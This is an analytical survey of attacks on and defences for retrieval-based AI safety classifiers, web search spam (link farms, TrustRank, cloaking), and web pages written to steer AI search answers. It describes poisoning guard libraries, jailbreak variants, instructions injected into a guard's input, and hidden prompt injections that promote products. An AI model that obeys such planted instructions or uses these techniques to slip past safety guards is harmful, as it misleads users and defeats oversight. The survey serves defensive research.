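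Some of the entries are poor. The explanation for one of the examples about an old man is an error message. A sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" is labelled unsafe, with the explanation that describing surgery may glorify self-harm, while a nearly identical sentence about a "confident hand" is labelled safe. Llama-3-70B was given each text with its label and had to justify the label, so it would presumably have written a fluent justification for a planted label too.

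### Disguised text and new entries

Chen, Shen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. Raising one by changing the flagging threshold usually lowers the other, and the area summarises both across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of unsafe prompts in the test set.

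The Class-RAG paper disguised the test prompts in eight ways and compared Class-RAG with two classifiers that do not use retrieval. One is WPIE, a small model that Meta had pre-trained on moderation data, and the other is Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on CoPro.

| Change to the text | WPIE | Llama-3-8B | Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Changed capitals | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
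| Added punctuation | 0.563 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Added text | 0.980 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Added spaces | 0.748 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merged words | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.738 | 0.697 | 0.805 |
| Typing errors | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Split words | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 |

Retrieval helps here, but the advantage depends on the test set and the embeddings. On a second test set, further from the training data, Class-RAG averages 0.920 and Llama-3-8B 0.915, and retrieval makes the results worse for merged and split words. With WPIE's embeddings in place of the original ones, Class-RAG's average falls to 0.912 on the first set, which removes nearly all of its gain over Llama-3-8B, and to 0.901 on the second, which is below Llama-3-8B's. A software tool made the disguises through mechanical edits, so an attacker who studied this particular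 classifier might do better.

With its original library, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on I2P++, an outside dataset that mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with ordinary photo captions. Chen, Shen and colleagues then added 1,691 entries from I2P++ and another outside dataset to the library, and the score rose to 0.791 without retraining. The average score across plain and disguised text rose from 0.235 to 0.677.

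The new entries came from a held-out part of the same datasets as the test prompts, so the result shows how well a library works once it contains examples similar to those prompts. The same is true of the tests in which Safety Context Retrieval had examples of each new jailbreak in its pool. Captions and prompts also differ in style, and some of the gain may come from telling the two styles apart.

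Adding only 212 entries to the library, about 3% of its enlarged size, raised the classifier's score on I2P++ from 0.229 to 0.548. With no retrieved examples, the classifier scored 0.377, so the original library's examples were worse than none for these prompts, even though nobody had tampered with them.

### A library with every label reversed

An operator who corrects the library needs the classifier's verdicts to change accordingly. To test whether they do, Chen, Shen and colleagues reversed the label of every entry, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test prompts again. Of 8,184 safe prompts, 8,142 (99.49%) changed from passed to flagged. Of 9,076 unsafe prompts, 1,115 (12.29%) changed from flagged to passed.

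The Class-RAG paper presents this as a test of instruction following, where a higher figure is better. Read as a test of a corrupted library, the same figures suggest that many harmless requests would be wrongly flagged, while most harmful ones would still be caught. The latter is only somewhat reassuring, because about one harmful prompt in eight (12.29%) would get through, and an attacker can choose which prompts to send.

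An attacker is unlikely to reverse 7,050 labels in practice. But for any one prompt, the reversal only swaps the labels on the four entries the classifier receives, so an attacker would need to control only those four. Someone who can only insert entries would have less influence. If they plant two near-copies of a harmless prompt and label them unsafe, the classifier still receives the two nearest genuine safe entries. The 99.49% is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a prediction. The 12.29% may not be an upper bound, because the reversed entries had no explanations and an attacker could write persuasive ones.

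Chen, Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with a memory of unsafe content. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of this training from that of fine-tuning the classifier on CoPro. They also list better use of safe examples as future work. This improvement would help operators correct false refusals, but it would also make the classifier less resistant to planted safe entries.

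Not every classifier that uses retrieval has that resistance. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tested one that retrieves passages of a hate-speech policy written by in-house experts. When the researchers removed a group from the policy's list of protected groups, the system classed 97–99% of test posts about that group as allowed. Its language model is designed to rely on the retrieved documents over what it learned in training. That is the right behaviour for enforcing a policy, but it also lets anyone who can edit the policy make the system more permissive as easily as stricter.

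Choi and colleagues tested deliberate poisoning of *Membrane*, whose memory pairs conditions for blocking with conditions for allowing. Their stronger attacker, who writes entries directly into the memory, raised false refusals from 10.8% to 32.1% at a poison rate of 20%. Entries meant to let harmful requests through barely raised attack success, which was 2.1% with a clean memory and never exceeded 2.5%. An attacker who could only influence the feedback from which the memory learns raised false refusals to 15.4%. Choi and colleagues credit the low attack success to the guard's prompt, which presents retrieved entries as context rather than binding verdicts. They did not model an attacker who also knows that prompt and targets the conditions for allowing.

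Training can also make a classifier less sensitive to bad examples. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, built a small guard at Apple that reads similar labelled queries. They warn that a single misleading example can destabilise its verdict. A harmless remark about disliking the colour black, for instance, may retrieve a racist sentence that shares most of its words. They therefore trained a larger model on altered examples, some of which contradict the true label, and used it to teach the small one. The larger model's training minimises

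L_total = L_train + λ L_adv

where L_train is the error with normal examples, L_adv is the error with altered ones, and λ sets how much the altered ones count. This works against the aim of Class-RAG's reversal test. A classifier that keeps its verdict when the examples are wrong may also be slower to change it when new examples are right.

### Retrieving known attacks or training on them

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) directly compared retrieval with retraining. They gave several defences a few successful examples of six jailbreaks, including Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per jailbreak to write variants with other harmful goals.

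The few-shot guard is Llama-Guard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, with the five most similar known attacks or variants, as measured by cosine similarity, included in its input. The fine-tuned guard is the same classifier after training on about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants and the same number of harmless prompts.

Peng and colleagues tested both guards on jailbreaks the guards had been given examples of and on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the examples used other codes. With one example per jailbreak, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar versions and 93.6% on altered ones. The few-shot guard also reduced both rates, but it blocked fewer attacks than the fine-tuned guard. It handled altered versions better than text-pattern filters or a simple classifier trained on embeddings did.

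All the defences also refused more harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the fine-tuned guard's refusals rose least. But this comparison of refusals favours the fine-tuned guard, because it had trained on WildChat queries and Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep its earlier refusal rate. The few-shot guard's five examples were always attacks, and it had not been trained to use them. A guard that also retrieved harmless examples, as Class-RAG does, might refuse less.

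The automatic variants could cause false refusals. Peng and colleagues show several that lost the harmful goal. One started as a request for bomb instructions and became a question about building a device to warn a community in an emergency, though it kept the jailbreak language. If it were stored as an attack, it could make the classifier more likely to flag real questions about emergency planning.

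### How entries gain approval

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes the most careful procedure, for a moderation system that labels a new case by a vote among similar past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and a batch passed only if agreement exceeded 95%. Cases from live operation go into a log separate from the index that the system searches, and moderators periodically audit a sample of them.

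Sampling catches widespread mistakes more reliably than it catches a few planted entries. If moderators read a random tenth of the log, the probability that every planted entry goes unread is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for four entries and 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 for sixteen. Keeping the log separate from the live index helps only if unread entries stay in the log.

Microsoft offers a commercial filter of this kind in Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Custom categories*, its rapid version compares text with stored samples using embedding search and a lightweight classifier, while an ordinary blocklist matches only exact wording. A customer names an incident, adds a few samples of the unwanted content and deploys it. The steps in Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* require only one account key to add, deploy and delete samples, and they don't include approval by a second person.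 An outsider would have to steal the key or deceive somebody who holds it. Because every sample is an example of something to block, an attacker who added samples could only cause over-refusal, and would have to delete some to let harmful content through.

*Membrane* can instead give unapproved entries less weight. It ranks a memory entry m for a query q by

score = w × (1 + cos(q, m)) / 2

where w is 1 for a vetted entry and 0.1 for an unvetted one. With this weighting, the planted entries in Choi and colleagues' tests never reached the guard, and false refusals returned to normal. The arithmetic explains why. An unvetted entry that matches the query perfectly scores 0.1, while a vetted entry with no similarity at all, at right angles to the query, scores 0.5. In practice this amounts to a ban on unvetted entries as long as there are enough vetted ones to fill the places. It would hold back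 an honest fix for a new jailbreak in the same way, until somebody had checked it.

### Libraries built from attackers' prompts

A library of attack examples needs text written by attackers, which would be contamination in most other collections. The most useful examples are often prompts that real attackers have just sent. Recording where each entry came from therefore helps less here than elsewhere, because a valuable entry and a planted one would both have a hostile author.

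*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lets a library of this kind grow without human review. The system compares each prompt with the three most similar stored attacks, then with summaries of known attack strategies, and finally checks the model's response. If the response check catches an attack that the prompt checks missed, the prompt becomes a candidate for the library. Starting from an empty library and using only this feedback, the system raised its detection rate on prompts from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned attacks with fixed wording quickly but did much worse on PAIR and TAP, which rewrite each prompt. With its libraries filled in advance, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

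Because the loop is automatic, an attacker can create a candidate entry by sending a prompt that passes the first checks and fails the last. These entries are always labelled "attack", so the more likely damage is over-refusal, as with false jailbreak reports. Chang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers who used paraphrases and injected instructions, but not attackers who planted entries. The system also collects prompts from public datasets, which anyone can publish, and it selects these datasets partly by popularity as a rough sign of quality.

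Protecting users' privacy makes such a library harder to inspect. Chang and colleagues say that the feedback loop keeps only anonymised material, such as summaries or embeddings, instead of users' raw prompts. Nobody can read an embedding to see whether an entry belongs in the library.

Attack prompts are also awkward to store because they are written to manipulate language models, and many guards are language models. Peng and colleagues got one jailbreak past Llama-Guard-2 by adding an instruction to each message on how the guard should judge it. If a library stored such a prompt, the same instruction would enter the guard's input whenever a similar query arrived. The instruction might have no effect inside a clearly labelled example, but a guard that reads stored attacks needs to be tested for this.

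Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how the response process worked might design attacks around it. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can corrupt this process so that the resulting classifier blocks harmless queries or misses harmful ones, although their finding concerned a retrained classifier, not a retrieved library.

An operator who cannot exclude hostile authors can still test an entry before using it. Peng and colleagues tested their text-pattern filters this way and sent back for revision any pattern that matched a known harmless prompt. An operator could similarly add a new entry to a copy of the library and count how many verdicts on harmless prompts change. This would catch an entry that affects common requests, but it could easily miss one aimed at a subject the test prompts do not cover.

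## Web search engines against keyword spam and link farms

Web search engines had to deal with hostile authors long before anyone built a library of prompts for a guard to read. Castillo and Davison (2010), in *Adversarial Web Search*, trace the problem to the mid-1990s, when researchers began applying retrieval methods to the web, where anyone could publish anything. Those methods had been developed for carefully chosen collections, such as those of libraries. A high place in the results brings visitors, and visitors bring money, so some people began to write pages for the ranking formula instead of for readers. Castillo and Davison quote a 2001 test for identifying such pages, based on whether the author would still have done the same thing if search engines did not exist.

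### Keyword stuffing

Early engines ranked pages mainly by their words. A simple score of this kind counts how often each query word w appears on a page p and gives rare words more weight:

score(q, p) = Σ f(w, p) × ln(N / n_w)

Here f(w, p) is the number of times w appears on page p, N is the number of pages in the index, and n_w is the number of pages that contain w. If one page in a thousand contains "mortgage", the word has a weight of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A page that uses it three times scores 20.7, and one that uses it a hundred times scores 691.

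Repeating words to raise this score is called keyword stuffing. Page authors often hid the repetitions from visitors, for instance by using white text on a white background, a trick Google still lists in its spam policies. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page's 1998 description of the first version of Google, reported that search engines had largely failed to use metadata, the descriptive text attached to a page, because page authors abused any text that visitors could not see.

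Search engines can partly counter keyword stuffing by giving each repetition of a word less weight. BM25, a word-matching formula that researchers still use as a baseline, replaces a word's count f with f(k + 1)/(f + k) for a page of average length. With k = 1.2, a common setting, three uses of a word count as 1.57 and a hundred count as 2.17, so the stuffed page's advantage falls from 33-fold to 1.4-fold.

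A cap on repetition does not stop pages that contain little except the query from ranking well. Brin and Page describe engines that favoured very short pages because they compared the word counts of the query and the page. For the search "Bill Clinton", one major engine returned a page containing only his name, a one-word insult and a picture. Spammers could also generate millions of pages, each aimed at a different variant of a phrase. By November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page among the top ten results for its own name.

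### PageRank

Brin and Page's answer was to use evidence that a page's author does not write. Their score, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score well. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and L(Tᵢ) is the number of links on page Tᵢ, then

p(A) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ p(Tᵢ)/L(Tᵢ)

N is now the total number of pages, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page wrote the first term without dividing by N, which multiplies every score by N and leaves the order unchanged.

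The formula describes a surfer who follows a random link with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. One link from a well-known page such as Yahoo's homepage could therefore raise a page's score more than links from many obscure pages.

Google also indexed the wording of each link with the page the link pointed to. This helped it find pages whose own text described them badly, but it also let other people attach words to a page. Before the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official page first. The links were real and came from many people, but those people had not chosen them independently.

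Commercial spammers manufactured the links themselves. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation.

### What a link farm gains

PageRank's weak point is its first term, which gives every page a score of (1 − c)/N even if no other page links to it. Anyone can create pages, and a link farm is a group of pages that collects these small scores and passes them to one target.

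Take m boosting pages that link only to the target, and a target that links back to all of them and to nothing else. No outside page links to the farm. Let b be the score of each boosting page and t the score of the target:

b = (1 − c)/N + ct/m

t = (1 − c)/N + cmb

Putting the expression for b into the equation for t gives

t = (1 − c)/N + cm(1 − c)/N + c²t

and therefore

t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + cm)/N

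Since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c), the target scores

t = (1 + cm) / (N(1 + c))

For c = 0.85 and m = 1,000, this is 851/(1.85N), or 460/N. The average page scores 1/N if every page has at least one outgoing link, so the target scores 460 times the average.

The farm's 1,001 pages together hold a score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but their links move much of it to the target. The target keeps its score high by linking back to the farm's other pages. If it linked to outside pages instead, and none of that score returned, it would have only 128/N. Weikum and Spaniol, in their lecture slides on the optimal farm, put the gain from this loop at a factor of 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6.

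Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that a spammer with a fixed set of pages gets the highest score for a target page when all the boosting pages link to it and it links back to them. They also showed that two spammers can do better by cooperating. If each has 1,000 boosting pages, linking their targets to each other instead of back to the boosting pages raises each target's score, by their formula, from 460/N to 851/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. Neither spammer has to create a new page.

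A single link from outside the farm can raise the target's score as much as dozens of links from inside it. A page with 100 times the average score and ten links passes 10/N along each link before damping. One such link to the target adds as much to its score as 67 more boosting pages would. Spammers could post such links on unmoderated message boards for almost nothing, whereas boosting pages require hosting and sometimes domain fees.

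### TrustRank and its hand-checked seeds

Brin and Page had already suggested a way to close the gap. They noted that the random jump could lead to one page or a chosen group of pages instead of to any page at all, and thought this could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, built a defence on that idea. Their score is

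t(A) = (1 − c) d(A) + c × Σ t(Tᵢ)/L(Tᵢ)

An expert checks a small set of pages by hand, and the s pages that pass become the seeds. d is 1/s for each seed and zero for every other page. All trust therefore starts at the seeds and spreads along links, weakening at each step and dividing among the links on each page.

The change removes (1 − c)/N from both farm equations, leaving b = ct/m and t = cmb. Substituting the first into the second gives t = c²t, and since c is less than 1, t must be zero. A farm that no trusted page leads to therefore has no trust, even if it has a million pages.

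A small graph shows the method's strength and its weakness. Honest page A links to honest pages B and C, which both link back to A. Target T exchanges links with three boosting pages. A is the only seed, and c = 0.85. In the last column, a spammer has posted a link to T in a comment on C.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after one link from C to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.209 | 0.541 | 0.327 |
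| B | 0.110 | 0.230 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.230 | 0.139 |
| T (target) | 0.274 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Each boosting page | 0.099 | 0 | 0.060 |

PageRank puts T first because T and its three neighbours form the same kind of structure as A and its two, only larger. TrustRank separates them because a person has vouched for A. But a single careless link to T puts it above two honest pages, and the farm's loop still multiplies whatever trust arrives by 3.6. Under TrustRank, the number of boosting pages no longer affects T's score, so a spammer has to acquire trusted links instead of creating pages, which is harder but not impossible.

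Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites in the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine. They wanted seeds from which trust would spread widely, so they ranked sites by where their outgoing links led. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory with its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, discarded those that no major directory listed, and examined 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government agency or company.

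"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" divided sites into 20 groups with equal total PageRank and examined a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second-highest group were spam. When the sites were ranked by TrustRank instead and split into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second-highest PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

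TrustRank works well for choosing top results but poorly for judging obscure sites, and it gave low scores to honest sites without good connections. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds. If an engine had accepted only the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the accepted sample sites would have been good, but it would have accepted only 55% of the good ones.

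A related test looks for link farms directly by comparing a page's ordinary PageRank p with a second score p̃, computed with only known good pages receiving the random jump. The ratio (p − p̃)/p is close to 1 for a page that depends on boosting and close to 0 for one that doesn't. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that the test flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and that about 95% of those were targets of very large farms. The test misses targets that get most of their score from links on good sites.

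### Copied and cloaked pages

A spammer also needs text to fill the pages, and the cheapest source is other people's. Engines look for near-copies so that one article cannot occupy several places in the results. A standard method cuts each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator counts the runs that both pages contain, and the denominator counts all the distinct runs on either page. A 1,000-word page has 996 runs. If a copyist changes ten words, spaced well apart, 50 runs change and the similarity is still 0.90. If the copyist changes every fifth word, the pages share no runs and the similarity is zero.

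Software that swaps in synonyms can make that many changes, but the result used to be hard to read. When Google (2012) announced a new anti-spam update, one of the spam pages it showed had text "spun" beyond recognition. Language models can now rewrite the same article fluently, so garbled prose is no longer a reliable sign of copying.

Cloaking defeats any test of a page's text by giving the search engine a different page from the one people see. Google's policies give the example of a site that shows travel destinations to the engine and discount drugs to visitors. An engine can test for cloaking by fetching the page both as its crawler and as an ordinary browser, then comparing the copies. A careful test needs several copies of each kind to measure how much the page normally varies, because news and advertisements also change honest pages between visits.

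The test fails if the site recognises the disguised visit. The 2005 AIRWeb research workshop on manipulated search included crawling without detection among its topics. Hackers also use cloaking to show inserted spam only to search engines, which can keep a site's owner from noticing it.

### Penalties, Penguin and learned detection

According to Gyöngyi and colleagues, search companies in the early 2000s employed specialists who constantly looked for spam. Once they identified a spam page, the engine stopped crawling it and dropped it from the index. This was slow and expensive, and it did not settle how to treat a site that was only partly spam.

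Google's Penguin update of April 2012 automated some of this work. It lowered the rankings of sites that appeared to break Google's rules, for instance by stuffing keywords or arranging unnatural links, and noticeably changed about 3.1% of English queries. The figure was 5% for Polish, where spam was more common. Cutts (2013), in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*, gave 2.3% for US English queries after the next major version. These figures measure how much the results changed and do not show how many of the changes were correct.

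The penalties could last a long time because Google refreshed Penguin's list of affected sites only occasionally. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*, sites caught in October 2014 waited nearly two years for a chance to recover, regardless of what they had fixed. Illyes (2016) announced in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* that Penguin would reassess pages as Google recrawled them and would discount spam instead of lowering a whole site's ranking.

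Discounting bad links instead of penalizing them also limits the harm a business can do by buying them for a competitor, an advantage Illyes does not mention. A site that benefited from such links may still never regain its old position. Google warns that repairs after a link spam update might not improve a site's ranking, presumably because the discounted links had been raising it.

In 2018 Google introduced SpamBrain, a machine-learned spam detection system. Such systems learn from pages that people have labelled as spam or honest, using features such as wording and link patterns. They can combine many weak signs of spam that no single rule would catch. Castillo and Davison described such methods in 2010. Google has published little about how SpamBrain works, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on the results Google reports.

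Google's spam-detection figures are hard to interpret. Google (2022) reported that SpamBrain identified nearly six times more spam sites in 2021, and Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report* gives a further fivefold increase for 2022, which makes a nearly thirtyfold rise in two years. Search Engine Journal adds that one update in 2022 detected 50 times more link-spam sites than the update before it. Better detection could explain these increases, but so could more spam, and the figures don't show how much spam the filter missed.

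### Bought links, hacked sites and expired domains

The seven-page graph showed how much a farm gains from a single trusted link. The simplest way to get one is to buy it. Google's rules forbid buying links for ranking, whether with money, goods or free products for reviewers, but allow paid links that are tagged so the engine won't count them. An untagged paid link looks the same as a sincere recommendation. The engine can look for patterns across many links, but a single discreet purchase from a respectable site gives it little evidence to detect.

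Some spammers attract links by offering something useful. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", pages that contain a real resource, such as copies of technical manuals, along with hidden links to spam. Other people link to the manuals in good faith, and search engines that treat links as a sign of trust then rank the spam higher.

An intruder who hacks a trusted site can add pages or hide links in existing ones without having to pay or persuade the owner, who may not notice. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) reported that its detector of defaced pages had previously checked only homepages and would now check deeper into sites. Nine years later, the problem was still large enough that Google counted a 70% reduction in hacked spam among its achievements of 2021, according to Search Engine Land's *Google SpamBrain*.

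When a website's owner stops renewing its domain, the domain expires and anyone may buy it, but old links from other sites still point there. Google's policies give the example of casino content on a former primary school's site. The people who linked to the school trusted it, so their links were honest when they made them but are now out of date. TrustRank addressed a version of this risk by choosing seed sites with a stable owner, but that protected only the 178 seeds, not the millions of sites that received trust from them.

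An operating site can also lend its reputation to outside material. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, which helps honest publishers but also makes space on a well-known site valuable. One of Google's examples of this practice is an educational site that hosts payday-loan reviews written by an outside company. Google has a policy under which it may demote such pages, but it no longer does so for users in the European Economic Area. For those users, it has lifted the earlier penalties and may instead rank the outside material separately from the host site.

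### How much spam gets through

Early estimates that Castillo and Davison cite, based on random samples, put spam at 70% of pages under .biz, 35% under .us and 20% under .com. Google reports that 99% of visits from its search in 2022 were free of spam. Both can be true, since a search engine may index a lot of spam but show little of it. But because Google's figure counts visits, it gives most weight to popular searches, many of which are for a particular bank's or shop's website and have an obvious right answer.

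In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied the kind of search where they expected defences against spam to be weakest. They took 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of web pages with BM25.

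Many review pages carry affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales. These links are legitimate, but they give publishers a reason to produce cheap reviews in bulk. The researchers also manually classified the sites that appeared most often.

| | Google, through Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
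| Spam among the most frequent sites | 4 of 45 | 14 of 62 | 19 of 62 | 1 of 30 |

All four engines returned pages with affiliate links more often than the 2.35% rate in the wider collection that ChatNoir draws on, as one would expect for shopping queries. Higher-ranked pages also tended to have more affiliate links and more repetitive text. The correlation between rank number and affiliate links was −0.99 across averages for each position, but one can infer little about any single page from those averages.

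ChatNoir's good result does not show that BM25 resists spam. Nobody earns money by spamming a research engine, and Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that pages optimised for Google may gain nothing under a formula as simple as BM25. An attacker who targeted ChatNoir could probably manipulate its rankings more easily than Google's.

Over the year, Google's updates removed many spam sites, some within days, but affiliate pages gradually recovered between updates. The pages in Bing's results that used affiliate links most heavily improved most, with the 95th percentile of links per page falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Some spam sites were on domains that had probably been sold or hijacked. Others started as plausible review sites and switched to mass-produced product lists once they ranked well. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a continuing contest between search engines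 and spammers in which neither side wins for long. The data end in 2023 and cover one heavily commercial kind of query, so they do not measure Google's results today.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests spam that is hard to call spam. The researchers took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 pages written by a small language model, which combined material from the originals and added distinctive keywords. When the model's pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled 81% of the top ten places when BM25 ranked the pages and 80% when a language model ranked them.

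These pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), so ranking them higher was not obviously a mistake. But the results became less diverse, because most of the top ones were now reworkings of the same few sources.

In a second test, Yu and colleagues added pages with plausible but false names and figures. At the same 67%, these pages took 19% of the top places when BM25 ranked them and less than 0.1% when the language model did. This result is encouraging, but the same small model wrote and ranked the pages, and they were not written to deceive that particular ranker.

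### What the defences depend on

Links are good evidence of a page's quality because they usually come from people who gain nothing by giving them. TrustRank's central assumption, that good pages seldom link to bad ones, is an observation about how people behave, and it becomes less true as links are bought and sold. Engines have also used searchers' behaviour as evidence, such as which pages they visit. Castillo and Davison point out that spammers can pose as ordinary searchers, so this evidence is useful only while the engine can recognise them.

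Secrecy makes all this evidence harder to fake. Google declined to name Penguin's signals when it announced the update, and in 2016 Illyes named only a few of the more than 200 signals he said Google used in total. A spammer who does not know which signals matter has to imitate every one that might, which takes more work than optimising for a known formula. It is unclear how much of the protection comes from secrecy. The organisers of AIRWeb invited papers on whether an open algorithm could succeed at all against adversaries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina published their optimal link farms anyway, because in their experience spammers already used every technique in the paper.

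These defences rely on people for judgements that automated systems cannot make. One researcher chose TrustRank's 178 seeds after weeks of reading, having first watched professional spam hunters at work. Google still uses human reviewers for some decisions and invites users to report spam. Much of the value of TrustRank and learned detection comes from applying a small number of human judgements to millions of pages, so one wrong judgement can affect many pages.

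A search engine cannot stop anyone from publishing, so its main sanction is to lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. Castillo and Davison note that social media sites have more control, since they can limit how fast users post, require tests that programs fail and ban accounts. The search engine's sanction works because most spam is a business with thin margins. In 2005 a typical spammer could expect a few dollars from a sale through Amazon or eBay and about six dollars from a sale of Viagra. So few visitors bought anything that the spammer needed millions of page views to make a profit. A defence that removes most of those views can put the spammer out of business even if some pages get through. That is much easier than defending against an attack that does its damage with a single success.

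## Web pages written to change the answers of AI search

A conventional search engine returns a list of links for the searcher to choose from. AI search tools, such as Perplexity, ChatGPT's search mode and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, usually rewrite the question as one or more queries, fetch and rerank some pages, and have a language model write a single answer from a handful of them. This is retrieval-augmented generation with the open web as the stored collection, so anyone who can publish a page can try to change the answer.

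Like any poisoned item, a planted page has to reach the model and then influence it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* writes the chance of success as

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where E means that the planted text reaches the model, and M means that the answer mentions whatever the attacker is promoting. If a page gets through half the time and the model uses it on 60% of those occasions, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. An experiment that hands the page straight to the model measures only the second factor, and the early figures on these attacks mostly come from such experiments.

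### Optimisation, planted falsehoods and hidden instructions

Much of the writing aimed at AI search is ordinary marketing. Marketers edit pages so that AI tools are more likely to retrieve and cite them, which they call generative engine optimisation (GEO). For example, a manufacturer might add accurate measurements to a product page, which also helps human readers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) compared relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages that it missed. Correct technical terms were associated with 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and statistics with 2.11 times. Keyword stuffing, an old spam technique, was associated with only 0.37 times the odds, so it may backfire here. Surprisingly, fluent prose was also associated with lower odds. These are all correlations among existing pages.

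Attackers can use the same techniques to plant a false claim. A hidden instruction is a prompt injection, a command to the model that is often written in tiny or white text.

Optimisation is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) found in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that inserted text worked best when it echoed the user's request. A camera they promoted this way was the only product in 36% of answers, compared with 0–9% otherwise. But matching a page to likely searches is also standard advice for honest publishers. To tell manipulation from optimisation, a search company might have to check whether each claim is true.

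### Product recommendations in 2024

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave language models the web pages of eight competing products and asked for recommendations, for each of 50 kinds of product. The first product in the answer scored 8, the second 7 and so on, and omitted products scored 0. For each kind, the researchers took the product with the lowest average score and had another language model write text for the top of its page. That model kept revising the versions that raised the score most.

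| Model writing the answer | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

Without an attack, GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended mostly on product names and very little on the pages, yet the inserted text moved products up by five places. The Sonar test comes closest to a real search tool. Pfrommer and colleagues put the altered pages on a web server and reused the text written for GPT-4 Turbo. They still gave the model the pages' addresses, so the test did not show whether a search would have retrieved them.

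Nestaas and colleagues tested Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search tool, with invented cameras on their own website. Before the attack, Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers and real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm in 57.9%. A hidden instruction raised the rate for the invented camera to 59.4% and left the rate for the real ones unchanged. The queries named the researchers' website because a new page about an unknown camera would not otherwise have appeared, but few real customers would ask that way. The figures predate protections that Microsoft added after the researchers disclosed the problem in March 2024.

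An instruction on one page can also promote a different page. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one page to cite only a newspaper they had invented. It worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, while direct attacks worked 95–100% of the time. But in 80% of the successes, the answer did not mention the page containing the instruction, so a reader who checked the citations would not have found the cause.

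### When every seller attacks

If these attacks work, a seller's competitors have a reason to copy them. The table uses invented numbers to show how many customers two sellers get per 100 searches, with Seller A's figure first.

| | B does nothing | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 40, 40 | 15, 60 |
| A attacks | 60, 15 | 25, 25 |

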